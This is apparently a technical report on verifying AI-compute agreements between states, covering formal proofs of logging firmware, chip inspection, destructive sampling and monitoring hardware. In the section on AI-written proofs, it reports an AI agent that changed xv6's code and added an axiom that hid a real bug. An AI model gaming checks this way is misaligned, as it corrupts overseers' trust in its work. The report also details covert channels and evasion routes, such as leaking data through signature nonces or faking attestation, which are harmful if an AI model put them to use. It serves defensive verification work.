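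Klein and colleagues verified a kernel that had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Their proof connects three levels of description. An abstract specification defines the effect of each request to the kernel. A more detailed specification, generated from a prototype written in Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code, which they proved refines the other two.

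About 80% of the properties the seL4 team proved concerned invariants, statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, every link in a list of waiting programs must point to the right neighbour. Invariants take a lot of work to prove because any function in the kernel might break one, so the proof has to cover every function. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the original effort at about 20 person-years and the proof at roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof per line of C.

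Later work extended the proofs to security properties and to the binary, though not on every processor. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the widest coverage for an ARM board. The proofs for that board show that one program cannot read or change another's data without permission, and that the binary matches the C code. For RISC-V, the instruction set of the control cores on Nvidia's GPUs, the page lists the security proofs but no binary proof, so an inspector of RISC-V firmware would still need a trustworthy compiler.

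seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains unproved. Each assumption would matter for a log.

| The proofs assume that | Consequence for a logging processor |
| --- | --- |
| About 340 lines of ARM assembly are correct | People have to review these lines by hand |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code set up the kernel correctly | The log could start from a bad state |
| The hardware matches the model and nobody has tampered with it | A voltage glitch makes the assumption false |
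| Devices that can write to memory directly behave properly | Another control processor could overwrite the log |
| The hardware has no leaks outside the model | Secrets could still escape through timing |

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the hardware assumptions. The project is describing its own product, but one would expect this pattern if the proof worked and the assumptions were the weak part.

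### Knox, Parfait and leaks through timing

seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing, which matters to both sides of an AI agreement. If a logging processor takes slightly longer to sign when certain bits of its key are 1, someone who times enough replies may recover the key and forge logs. Firmware could also leak the host's secrets through deliberate delays in its replies.

Researchers at MIT tackled this problem for hardware security modules, small devices that hold a key and do one job with it. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced Knox, which compares the signals on a device's wires with a specification of its function. The researchers applied Knox to three devices, covering the hardware, software and timing. But Knox compares the specification with the circuit in a single step, and its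 automated solver could not do this for public-key cryptography. A log needs public-key signatures, so Knox would not be enough.

*Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents Parfait, which divides the proof from specification to circuit into four steps. These connect five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, its translation into C, the assembly code, and the circuit with the firmware inside it. If each level refines the one before, the circuit refines the specification.

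The kind of refinement they use is stricter than the one in the counter example. It compares two arrangements:

`real device  ≈  emulator + specification`

On the left, an observer can set every input wire of the device and read every output wire at every clock cycle. On the right, the same wires connect to an emulator instead. The emulator can send commands to the specification and receive its outputs, but it has no access to the device's secrets. The device passes if some emulator can produce exactly the same signals as the real device at the same clock cycles. Anything the observer can learn from the wires must therefore already be in the specification's outputs.

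For a logging processor, the emulator would receive one signed entry a minute. If the real firmware encoded part of the host's model in the delay before each reply, no emulator could imitate it, because the signed entries don't contain the model. A proof that the emulator matches the device therefore gives the host evidence that the firmware sends nothing but the log. The same theorem helps the inspector, because it also requires the device to return the answers in the specification, which contain the full difference between readings.

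Parfait lets a device's running time depend on the command it receives but not on its internal state. A logger's specification should therefore treat the counter reading as internal state and make the command a bare request for the next entry. Otherwise the timing could reveal the count to an inspector who is supposed to receive only the hash.

The team verified two applications, one that signs certificates and one that hashes passwords, on two open-source RISC-V processors, Ibex and the smaller PicoRV32. Ibex comes from OpenTitan, an open root-of-trust project, and its designers did not build it with proofs in mind.

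| Device | Specification | Software | Hardware | Time to check the hardware proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signer on Ibex | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 13,500 lines | 80 hours |
| Signer on PicoRV32 | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 3,000 lines | 100 hours |
| Password hasher on Ibex | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 13,500 lines | 6 minutes |
| Password hasher on PicoRV32 | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 3,000 lines | 8 minutes |

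The proofs are short, at about 500 lines for the signer's software and about 310 for the Ibex hardware. Solvers automate much of the work, and the team reused HACL*, a cryptography library that already had proofs. Moving to the second processor took two hours and ten new lines, though the people who did it had written the framework.

The hardware check found that HACL* ran in constant time on both processors and needed no corrections. The team's own code needed more care, because signing can fail for several reasons and a program that stopped at the first failed check would reveal through its timing which check had failed. The team's code therefore always computes a signature and blanks it out at the end if any check failed.

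The verified signer makes 1.1 signatures a second on Ibex, while two commercial devices make 12.5 and 13.7. Most of the slowdown comes from the CompCert compiler, which has its own correctness proof but produces slower code than ordinary compilers do. The signer is still over 60 times as fast as it would need to be to sign a log once a minute.

Other limits matter more. The guarantee covers only digital signals, so the device could still leak information through its power use, heat or radio emissions. The method works for simple processors, but the team expects to need new ideas for fast processors that execute instructions out of order. Governments that reran the proofs would also have to trust more than a single small proof checker, because Parfait relies on a large automated solver called Z3 and on paper arguments that join its separate proofs.

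### Hidden data in signatures

A logging program can leak secrets while sending only correct entries with valid signatures. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature that Parfait's signer uses, needs a new secret number k each time. The signature is a pair (r, s), where r depends only on k, and

`s = (z + r × d) / k   (mod n)`

Here z is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Any suitable k gives a valid signature, so dishonest firmware can keep trying values until the last eight bits of the signature match a byte it is programmed to send. This takes 256 attempts on average. Parfait's hardware produces eight signatures a second with an ordinary compiler, so the search usually takes less than a minute.

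At one byte a minute, a single chip would leak a 32-byte encryption key in about half an hour, and a host monitoring the traffic would detect nothing unusual. Copying a large model at that rate would take far too long.

The inspector has its own reason to worry about k. Anyone who can predict it can rearrange the formula:

`d = (s × k - z) / r   (mod n)`

One signature is then enough to recover the private key and forge the log from then on.

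Parfait's specification removes the choice of k by computing it as a keyed hash of a number that rises by one with every signature. Each step has exactly one permitted signature, so firmware that searches for a convenient k fails the proof. Without a proof, deterministic signing would do little for the host, because an outsider who lacks the secret hash key can't tell whether the firmware followed the rule. Alternatively, with a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, the host could close this channel by checking each signature.

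In Parfait's signer, the user loads the secret hash key together with the signing key, and anyone who keeps a copy of the hash key can compute the nonce k for every signature. For an AI agreement, the chip could instead generate the hash key from randomness that both sides contribute.

The other free values in an entry need similar treatment. The specification takes `time` as an input, so if the firmware does not control the clock, it cannot hide data in the low digits of `time`. The host should supply the random value that stops an inspector from guessing the counts.

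### Proofs written by AI

A specialist would need months to verify even a few hundred lines of logging firmware at seL4's rate of about 435 lines of C per person-year. AI systems have quickly reduced this effort. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 proved about 27% of 340 seL4 theorems in an earlier test. Their own model, small enough to run locally, proved 52% of a different set of 660 theorems. But *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes language models failing on a seL4 theorem even after several rounds of error messages from the proof assistant.

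Newer models that can run the proof assistant themselves do far better. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proved every lemma it was given, including all 318 in a library where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), who also worked on Knox and Parfait, had AI agents verify an entire operating system. The system, xv6, is used for teaching, and its kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about the binary, and it covers boot code, assembly and several processors running at once, much of which seL4's proof leaves out. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers.

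The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of specifications and proof. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts and had to design the main abstractions themselves, because the agents were bad at designing them. A government without experts like them would probably have had a harder time.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, one of which is relevant to attestation. The kernel didn't clear the processor's cache of recent instructions after loading a new program, so the processor could run leftover instructions from an earlier program. A logging chip with a similar flaw could attest the hash of its new firmware while executing parts of the old firmware. The work also exposed a bug in the formal model of RISC-V used to define how the hardware behaves.

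AI also makes updates easier to handle. Any change to xv6 produces a new binary and breaks many proofs. For the 25 updates the researchers could measure, the agents repaired the proofs in a median of 35 minutes and a maximum of 12 hours. Checking the whole proof takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. An inspector could reasonably demand a proof with every firmware update, including urgent security fixes.

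*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes AI agents writing and verifying security software in SPARK, estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance has fallen by a factor of 20 to 40. But the prover missed some defects, in one case because nobody had specified the property that mattered, even though the proof was correct. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that its author, directing AI agents in his spare time, sent a verified circuit for fabrication within weeks. It also argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust.

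In the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly relied on a vacuous theorem about surviving crashes. The theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it didn't cover data saved before a crash. The checker accepted it because it was still true. The researchers learned of the problem near the end of the project, when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished. An agent had already recorded it in a long design document that neither of them had read in full.

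In another case, an agent that could not complete a proof changed xv6's code and added an axiom (a statement the checker accepts without proof), which hid a real bug. An inspector can catch an added axiom automatically, because the proof assistant lists every axiom a theorem depends on. But a person has to read what a theorem states to find out that it is empty. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of the RISC-V model. The one-counter specification is much shorter, though it would also need a hardware model.

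A rival government might also worry that a vendor's AI had found a bug in the proof checker and written a false proof that exploits it. Using two checkers from different developers would make this much harder. The xv6 researchers have since had an agent translate their whole proof from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean, with far less supervision than the original work needed.

### Gaps in the specification

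The one-counter specification has at least two mistakes that a proof would not reveal. One is that it defines what each entry contains but never requires an entry to appear, so firmware that never logs anything would satisfy it. Similarly, the main xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print but does not guarantee that it will print anything.

The other mistake is in `mod 2^64`. A fully busy A100 would overflow a 64-bit operation counter in a little over 16 hours. If the host delayed an entry until 17 hours after the previous one, the counter would have wrapped around past its old reading, and the entry would show only about 3% of the operations. The program would still match the specification. If somebody noticed the two mistakes, an inspector could deal with both by rejecting any log with a gap of more than an hour.

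The seL4 developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they intended. Two governments could run the specification itself on sample readings and check whether the results match what their experts expect.

### How much code a proof can cover

| System | Code | Proof | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
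| Parfait's signer on Ibex | 2,300 lines of software, 13,500 of hardware | About 810 lines, plus HACL*'s proofs | Not reported separately |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | About 1.27 million lines, including specifications and proofs of user programs | 102 days for two researchers with AI agents |

These projects proved different things, so the rows can't be used to calculate effort per line of code, but all three programs are small. The xv6 kernel's binary is about 41 kilobytes, and the firmware for Nvidia's GPU System Processor is hundreds of times larger. Even if AI agents could write a proof for firmware that large, both governments would first have to agree on a specification for everything it does, including functions the vendor regards as trade secrets. Verifying only a separate logging processor would be far easier.

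### The counter outside the proof

The one-counter proof takes `now` as given, so it would still hold if the counter covered only half the arithmetic units.

Parfait's method could probably extend to the counter, because it is a simple circuit that adds one for each pulse. Proving that every arithmetic unit sends a pulse for every operation would be much harder. That proof would need the accelerator's closed RTL, which describes thousands of units working in parallel and is far larger than any circuit Parfait has handled. An easier proof might cover only the part of each unit that starts an operation, if the vendor would publish the RTL for that part.

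The proof would then be about the RTL. A factory could still make a chip with a different circuit.

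## Checking that the chip matches its published design

If the factory makes a different circuit from the one in the RTL, a proof about the RTL does not cover the manufactured chip. The two governments' work on the source code and the build also loses its value, because they rely on the chip itself to report which firmware it is running. For example, someone could add a small circuit beside the one that computes hashes. When the chip loads altered firmware, the added circuit would substitute the approved version's hash, and the attestation would match. Someone would have to inspect the silicon to find the added circuit.

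### Why nobody can hash a chip

Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer who builds open-source computers, says in *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem* that he has no inherent reason to trust open hardware, whose design is published, any more than closed hardware.

He compares hardware with software. The Linux kernel has more than 25 million lines of code, and hardly any of its users read them. They can rely on experts who do, because a hash shows that their own copy is the one the experts examined. Hardware has no equivalent of a hash, so an expert can spend a month studying one chip and still not know whether the chip in the next server is the same.

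A computer can also check a program's hash just before running it. Huang's talk *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware* explains that where the check happens matters more than when. If a user checks a file on disk, someone can still change it before it reaches the processor. The laboratory that examines a chip is far from the data centre, and couriers, customs officers and warehouse staff may handle the chip in between. The most thorough examinations also destroy the chip.

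Huang had individual users in mind, but two governments can do more because they have laboratories and can spare some chips for destructive testing. An open design is considerably more useful to them than a closed one, because it shows the laboratories what they should find.

### Comparing silicon with a layout

A chip has transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. Design software turns the RTL into a list of standard cells (small ready-made circuits such as logic gates) and the connections between them. It then places the cells and routes the wires to produce the layout, a file with the exact shapes in every layer.

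Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector has to compare the silicon with the layout, and the layout with the design. Caliptra's public files include the RTL but not the physical layout, so the vendor would have to supply that. For the second comparison, engineers can work out the circuit from the layout, or run the design software again and see whether it produces the same file. But the software may give a different result each time, and running it for one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

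For the first comparison, a laboratory can strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons to show details far too small for ordinary light. The microscope images only the surface, so the laboratory must first remove whatever lies above each layer. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping several copies of the chip to different depths and photographing them all at once. This works well if the copies are identical, but the test is weaker if someone has altered only a few chips, because the laboratory sees just one layer of each.

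A specialised X-ray method can image the transistors without destroying the chip, but it needs an X-ray source the size of a building.

### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a laboratory can find small changes in a chip. It used four real chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) process generations, where a smaller number means a newer and denser process. A red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, and a blue team had to find them. The study assumed an honest designer and a malicious factory or shipper.

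The red team changed the design files instead of manufacturing altered chips, so the real chips no longer matched the files. Some of the mismatches looked like added cells, with logic where the design had only a blank filler cell. Others looked like replaced cells, such as one type of logic gate in place of another.

The blue team worked from the back of the chip, which let it reach the cells without stripping the wiring. It milled and etched away the silicon underneath, then photographed the cells with an electron microscope. Software joined the photographs, lined them up with the layout and cut out a picture of every cell. The software detected added cells by looking for vias, small vertical contacts found in logic cells but not in filler cells. It detected replaced cells by comparing each picture with a reference picture of the same cell type.

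| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

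The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the newest chip. About 0.015% of all cells were false alarms, many of them caused by dust or debris. One person could look through the 360 pictures from the 28 nm chip in a day.

This is strong evidence that a factory cannot easily add logic to a chip of these generations undetected if a laboratory has the layout. The evidence on replaced cells is weaker, because the red team chose its positions at random, whereas a real attacker would look for two cell types that are hard to tell apart. The photographs also don't show the layers of wiring above the cells, so a changed wire between two correct cells could go undetected. Puschner and colleagues think better microscopes and software would improve detection, and they have published their images and code for others to try.

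Current AI accelerators are made on processes several generations newer than 28 nm, and nobody appears to have published a comparable detection test on one of those processes. A later contest used a 7 nm process, but it was about prevention. Four teams with a total of 23 chip designers tried to create layouts that an attacker could not exploit, and three attackers looked for weaknesses. Even highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses, so a careful layout does not remove the need to check the finished chip.

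Some changes alter a transistor's electrical behaviour but not its visible shape, so ordinary microscope images would not show them. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that close examination of a small area might reveal even some unusual analogue changes. A laboratory that reports "no difference found" should say which kinds of difference its method could have detected.

### Infrared light through an intact chip

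Huang (2023) introduced an inspection method that leaves the chip working. Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nm. In many modern packages, the chip lies face down with its bare back exposed. An inspector shines infrared light through the back, and a camera records the reflections from the lowest metal layers. An ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can do this, and a suitable inspection camera costs about $180. *Open-IRIS*, Becker's undergraduate thesis at MIT, describes a low-cost version with fully open plans.

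The infrared images show details down to about a micrometre (1,000 nm). Memory blocks and large circuits are easy to recognise, but a single logic gate on a 28 nm chip is too small to see. Huang therefore combines the images with self-tests, in which the chip runs known inputs through its own logic. A malicious chip could still pass a self-test by including a circuit that supplies the right answers, but if the test is complicated enough, that circuit has to be large enough to show up in the images.

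A chip designer could hide a few kilobytes of memory that respond only after a secret sequence of words, and software would have practically no chance of finding them. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang examined images of the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip, and found that the number of memory blocks matched the published source code. He could also count the columns in each block from the circuits at their edges, but he couldn't see individual rows. He concludes that inspection reduces the possible hidden memory from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most.

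A few dozen bytes is still enough to hold a copy of a cryptographic key. Huang thinks such an attack is not worthwhile, because the attacker would need a custom memory block, which factories generally refuse to make, and somewhere to hide the logic that uses it. This argument is weaker if the attacker is a government that can give the factory orders. Huang recommends following up on any suspicious structure with an electron microscope.

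The main attraction of this imaging method for an inspector is that the host keeps its chips, so the inspector could check thousands of them where they are installed. Checking an accelerator would be slow, partly because technicians would have to remove the cooling plate that covers the back of the chip. *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) describes a machine that photographs one patch 0.8 mm wide at a time and joins the images. A large accelerator of about 800 square millimetres would need well over a thousand patches. Newer manufacturing processes also fit more circuitry into each micrometre, which the image blurs, so a larger addition to the design could go unseen.

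### A chip made for inspection

Huang designed the Baochip-1x, a microcontroller about 4 mm on a side, partly so that people could inspect it with infrared light. Huang (2026) writes in *Our Campaign Has Launched!* that the package is meant specifically to make this inspection easier. The chip's evaluation board went on sale in March 2026.

*Baochip-1x* says that the source is public for every part of the chip that computes on data. The closed parts include the internal bus, which carries data between components, the USB connection, and analogue circuits such as the voltage regulators. Huang calls these parts effectively wires, since data should come out of them unchanged. On a logging chip, however, a closed bus could halve counts only after a trigger, and tests that compare the data at both ends might miss it.

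The chip also shows how an inspectable processor might get into a commercial product. Huang, who had no investors, added his five processors to unused space on a chip that Crossbar was already making, where they take up a couple of per cent of the area. An accelerator vendor could fit a logging processor into spare space in the same way. Four of Huang's processors use PicoRV32, one of the two processor designs in Parfait's proofs. Crossbar's own version of the chip runs on a proprietary Arm processor. The Baochip also contains that processor, where it is inactive, though an infrared image cannot confirm that.

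### How many chips to destroy

Destructive tests can cover only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips is altered and the inspector tests n chips chosen at random, each test misses the altered ones with probability 1 − f. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

`P = 1 − (1 − f)^n`

For small f, the inspector needs about 3/f tests to reach 95%.

| Share of chips altered | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
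| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The right value of f depends on how many chips a host would have to alter to cheat. A thousand A100s running at their peak rate for a year perform about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. A host with 100,000 A100s would have to alter at least 1% of them to hide such a run completely, so about 300 tests would give the inspector a 95% chance of finding an altered chip. At $30,000 per accelerator, those tests would destroy $9 million worth of chips. If the host had a million accelerators, a thousand altered chips would be 0.1% of the total, and the inspector would need about 3,000 tests, destroying about $90 million worth of chips. In both cases the inspector destroys 0.3% of the chips.

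Destructively testing a sample of chips would protect the host better against a remote shutdown than against a leak. A vendor that wanted to be able to shut down a whole country's accelerators would have to alter most of them, so the host would probably find an altered chip by testing a handful. But a single altered chip might be enough to leak a valuable model, and to have a 95% chance of finding one among 100,000, the host would have to destroy 95,000. Isolating its network would be a better defense against leaks.

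The formula assumes that the choice is random. The inspector should pick serial numbers only after the host has declared all its chips, and should make sure that nobody swaps a chip on its way to the laboratory. The host will want the inspector to choose before the chips have processed any secrets, as in the nuclear procedure of selecting from identical copies. If the host claims that a selected chip recently failed, the inspector should count it as altered. The inspector should also take a separate sample from each new delivery.

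It also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it tests. If it recognises only half of them, the effective fraction is f/2, and the inspector needs 598 tests instead of 299 at f = 1%. This correction works only if the misses are random. If a replaced cell looks just like the original, the laboratory will miss it on every chip, and more tests will not help.

False alarms also increase with the number of samples. At the 28 nm chip's false-alarm rate, 299 samples would produce more than 100,000 suspicious pictures for each square millimetre. Dust seldom lands in the same place twice, so photographing the same spot on a second chip can usually show whether dust caused the alarm. However, this comparison can only detect changes made to the whole batch. To rule out a change to one chip, the laboratory has to clean that chip and photograph it again.

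### Keeping the logging circuit small and separate

At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an 800 mm² accelerator, and about a thousand years to photograph 299 of them. It would need less than four hours to photograph a 0.1 mm² logging block, and about seven weeks to photograph that block on all 299 samples, not counting the time to prepare each chip. At 28 nm, a block of that size can hold about 150,000 cells. A newer process would need finer and slower photographs, though the block would be smaller.

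The vendor would have to lay the block out as a separate rectangle, because design software otherwise tends to mix cells from different functions, and the inspector would then have to search a much larger area. The inspector would also have to check every wire that crosses the block's edge, including those for power, clock and reset, and would need images of the counter and its connections to the arithmetic units, which lie partly outside the block.

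A small block does little to protect the host, because a hidden circuit that leaks data or stops the chip could be anywhere on the accelerator.

Another option is to put the logging processor on its own small chip, made on an older process. At 65 nm the blue team found every change and had only six false alarms. A processor that signs one entry a minute doesn't need a modern process, and destroying samples of it would cost far less than destroying accelerators. The accelerator would still supply the counts, and the host could try to tamper with the connection between the two chips. (The next section covers designs that avoid sharing a chip.)

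The separate chip could also be an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user loads as data. Huang chose one for an earlier secure device because the owner can load the circuit in a different random arrangement each time. An attacker who had altered a few fixed spots on the FPGA would not know which part of the circuit would be placed there.

### Watching the factory

Inspectors could also watch the chips being made, which Baker and colleagues list as an alternative or an addition to destructive sampling. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate with that layer's pattern, and uses the same masks for many chips. An inspector who compares the masks with the layout checks the pattern for all of those chips at once. Masks can be edited, as Huang has done himself, and factories can change them late in the process, so the masks need seals after the inspector checks them.

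Oversight would also make sampling more effective. An attacker who alters the masks alters every chip printed with them, so a few destructive tests should find the change. To alter just 0.1% of the chips, the factory would normally need different masks and a separate production run. Observers who count wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) could notice the extra wafers. Someone could still swap chips during packaging or shipping, which observers in the factory would not see.

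The harder problem is finding observers both sides accept. The US Defense Department runs a Trusted Foundry programme for its own chips, but a Chinese inspector has no reason to rely on it. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing production data without exposing trade secrets. They found that no single technique gives enough protection, and they would concentrate the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most harm. A logging block would be a strong candidate for those checks.

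The chip industry is working on production records for its own reasons, including preventing counterfeits. *Silicon Provenance*, from the industry association SEMI, describes using digital signatures to link a chip's design files, its manufacturing data and the finished part. Such records would make it harder to substitute one chip for another unnoticed, but a dishonest factory could still sign false records.

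Oversight also comes too late for accelerators already in data centres when an agreement begins. Inspectors could check those only by destructively examining samples and by taking infrared images.

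## Designs for verifying AI agreements between rival states

Replacing the accelerators already in data centres with ones made under inspection would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to verify an AI agreement without relying entirely on the accelerator's own silicon. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate processor that both sides can audit. Baker and colleagues propose combining evidence from the chips with outside sensors and human sources. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device in which no chip has to be trusted by both sides.

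### The guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne wrote the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. A guarantee processor beside the accelerator would monitor how the host uses the accelerator, check that use against agreed rules and sign a certificate of the result. The host's models and data would not have to leave the machine. The guarantee processor could do the work of the separate logging processor proposed earlier, but it would need to be far more powerful. Petrie and Aarne would like it to recompute samples of the accelerator's work, which they think would take about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip.

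Ideally, the guarantee processor would sit on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, a position called an interlock. An inspector could then see everything that goes in or out without understanding the accelerator's internal design. The network card is a promising place for it, because some data-centre owners already replace that card with another maker's. But an interlock cannot observe the accelerator's arithmetic directly, so it would still have to estimate the number of operations from the accelerator's counters, its power use or the programs sent to it.

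Interlocks could also add up the operations in a training run across many accelerators. In the flexHEG scheme, each interlock keeps a separate figure for every accelerator that has contributed to its data, and sends the whole list with any data it passes on. The receiving interlock keeps the higher figure for each accelerator. This avoids the double counting that a single running total would cause. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which adds up to the correct total of 3,000. A single running total would reach 5,000, because A would add the 3,000 reported by B to its own 2,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

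A host could try to defeat this by saving a partly trained model and feeding it back in later as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock hash incoming data and an auditor then confirm where it came from. Alternatively, the rules could require the host to wait several months before using the data, which would make restarting a run this way very slow.

A sealed enclosure would protect the guarantee processor and the accelerator from tampering. For a usage log, the enclosure only has to show whether someone has opened it. If the agreement also restricts future use, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to permanently disable the accelerator if it detects tampering, for example by discharging capacitors into the accelerator. A host that fears remote shutdown would have good reason to refuse this, since a false alarm or a hidden trigger could destroy its chips.

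### Votes among processors from different makers

Petrie and Aarne's simplest defence against a backdoor in the guarantee processor is to publish its design and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips, as in the previous section. They also suggest putting some or all of the processor's logic on an FPGA. An FPGA's regular structure may be easier to compare with its design, and anyone can audit the circuit that the owner loads. Like Huang, they would vary the circuit to make tampering at the factory harder.

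A third proposal is to buy guarantee processors from different manufacturers, give them all the same instructions and compare the outputs. A disagreement between two processors shows that something is wrong but not which one is at fault, so a third is needed to settle the output by majority.

Suppose an American, a Chinese and a Swiss maker each supply one processor. After an A100 runs at full load for a minute, two processors report 1.87 × 10^16 operations and the third reports half that. The log records the figure that two processors agree on, and inspectors remove the third to examine it. An attacker would have to corrupt two makers in the same way to get a false count into the log.

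The vote does not check the accelerator's counter, and all three processors will produce the same wrong number if they run the same faulty firmware. The component that counts the votes could also misreport the result, but the inspector can avoid relying on it by having each processor sign its own result and comparing the three results.

More processors also mean more chances for a leak, because a processor with a hidden transmitter can send out data even if the others outvote it. Petrie and Aarne warn that using several makers may also make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator. For instance, if the accelerator stops whenever the processors disagree, any one of the three makers could shut it down.

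### When the designer is a suspect

Hardware security researchers usually distrust a chip's manufacturer, or the people who handle the chip afterwards, and trust its designer. Baker and colleagues also consider a designer under orders from a hostile government. They suggest how an inspector could check each layer of the system.

| Layer | Confirming that it matches what the vendor disclosed | Dealing with a flaw |
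| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system and verification software | Secure boot | Patch it |
| Firmware | Secure boot, plus physical examination of the memory that stores it | Patch it, unless it is in read-only memory |
| Hardware | Destructive examination of samples, or oversight of the factory | Stop using the chip, or rely on other evidence |

They would also look for flaws in the disclosed design of every layer, using expert attacks, standard tests and, where the code is small enough, formal proofs. Several of their suggestions deal with problems that remain even when the source code is open.

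Reproducible builds give an inspector reliable reference hashes for a single public program. Some chips, however, combine the hashes of many pieces of code as they start, and some of that code may belong to the host. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides simulate a correct start-up together on a machine that keeps the code confidential, and record the resulting hashes. Both sides would already have to trust that machine and have enough information from the vendor to simulate the chip accurately.

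Baker and colleagues would revoke the designer's signing key so that the designer could not approve altered firmware. They suggest that the authority to sign firmware could perhaps pass to the inspector. A host would be unlikely to accept an inspector having sole control, because the inspector could then add a shutdown function. Dividing the authority among several states would be safer.

The chip also has to keep running the approved firmware between checks. Earlier sections described a counter that rises whenever the chip runs without it. Baker and colleagues list other methods:

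- A firmware update could permanently remove the option to switch off secure boot. Vendors have tried this before, but attackers found ways around it.
- The inspector could demand an attestation at random moments and allow very little time for the reply, so that a host running altered firmware could not swap the approved version back in.
- The chip could hold a password from the inspector in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If the chip can no longer return the password, it has probably restarted.
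- Electricity meters could show whether the chip has been running continuously.

Random demands require a connection to the chip, but a worried host is advised to isolate its network. The password would show that a chip had restarted, but a host might keep the password if it altered the firmware without restarting the chip.

Baker and colleagues doubt that these measures would make today's accelerators trustworthy, because they think the chips probably have security flaws that no update can repair. They would therefore add sensors outside the chip, which can come from suppliers the inspector trusts and don't have to compete on speed. The sensors also have weaknesses, since inspectors have to infer what a chip is doing from its power use or network traffic.

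They also want whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, because large-scale cheating involves many people. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told them that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's mask. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These measures need little new technology and could start early in an agreement. But a state could restrict the cheating to a few carefully vetted people, and as AI takes over more of the work, fewer employees will know enough to report violations.

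### A gateway with no shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the data entering and leaving a data centre instead of the operations on each chip. Their gateway would give the inspector a hash of all this traffic, while the host keeps the data. If the host secretly trained a forbidden model, it would have to send the model out through the gateway, and the inspector could later ask the host to explain that traffic.

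The main component is a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre so that two receivers get the same signal. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya explains that one common type is two strands of glass fused together. It has no transistors or firmware, so both sides can inspect it far more easily than a processor. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop a receiver from sending anything back.

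For data leaving the cluster, the gateway works as follows:

1. The two sides generate random numbers together in advance. Each sends a hash of a number it has chosen, then reveals the number, and a fixed rule combines the two. If the host chose 1011 and the inspector 0110, a rule that writes 1 wherever the digits differ gives 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because it committed to its number before seeing the other's.
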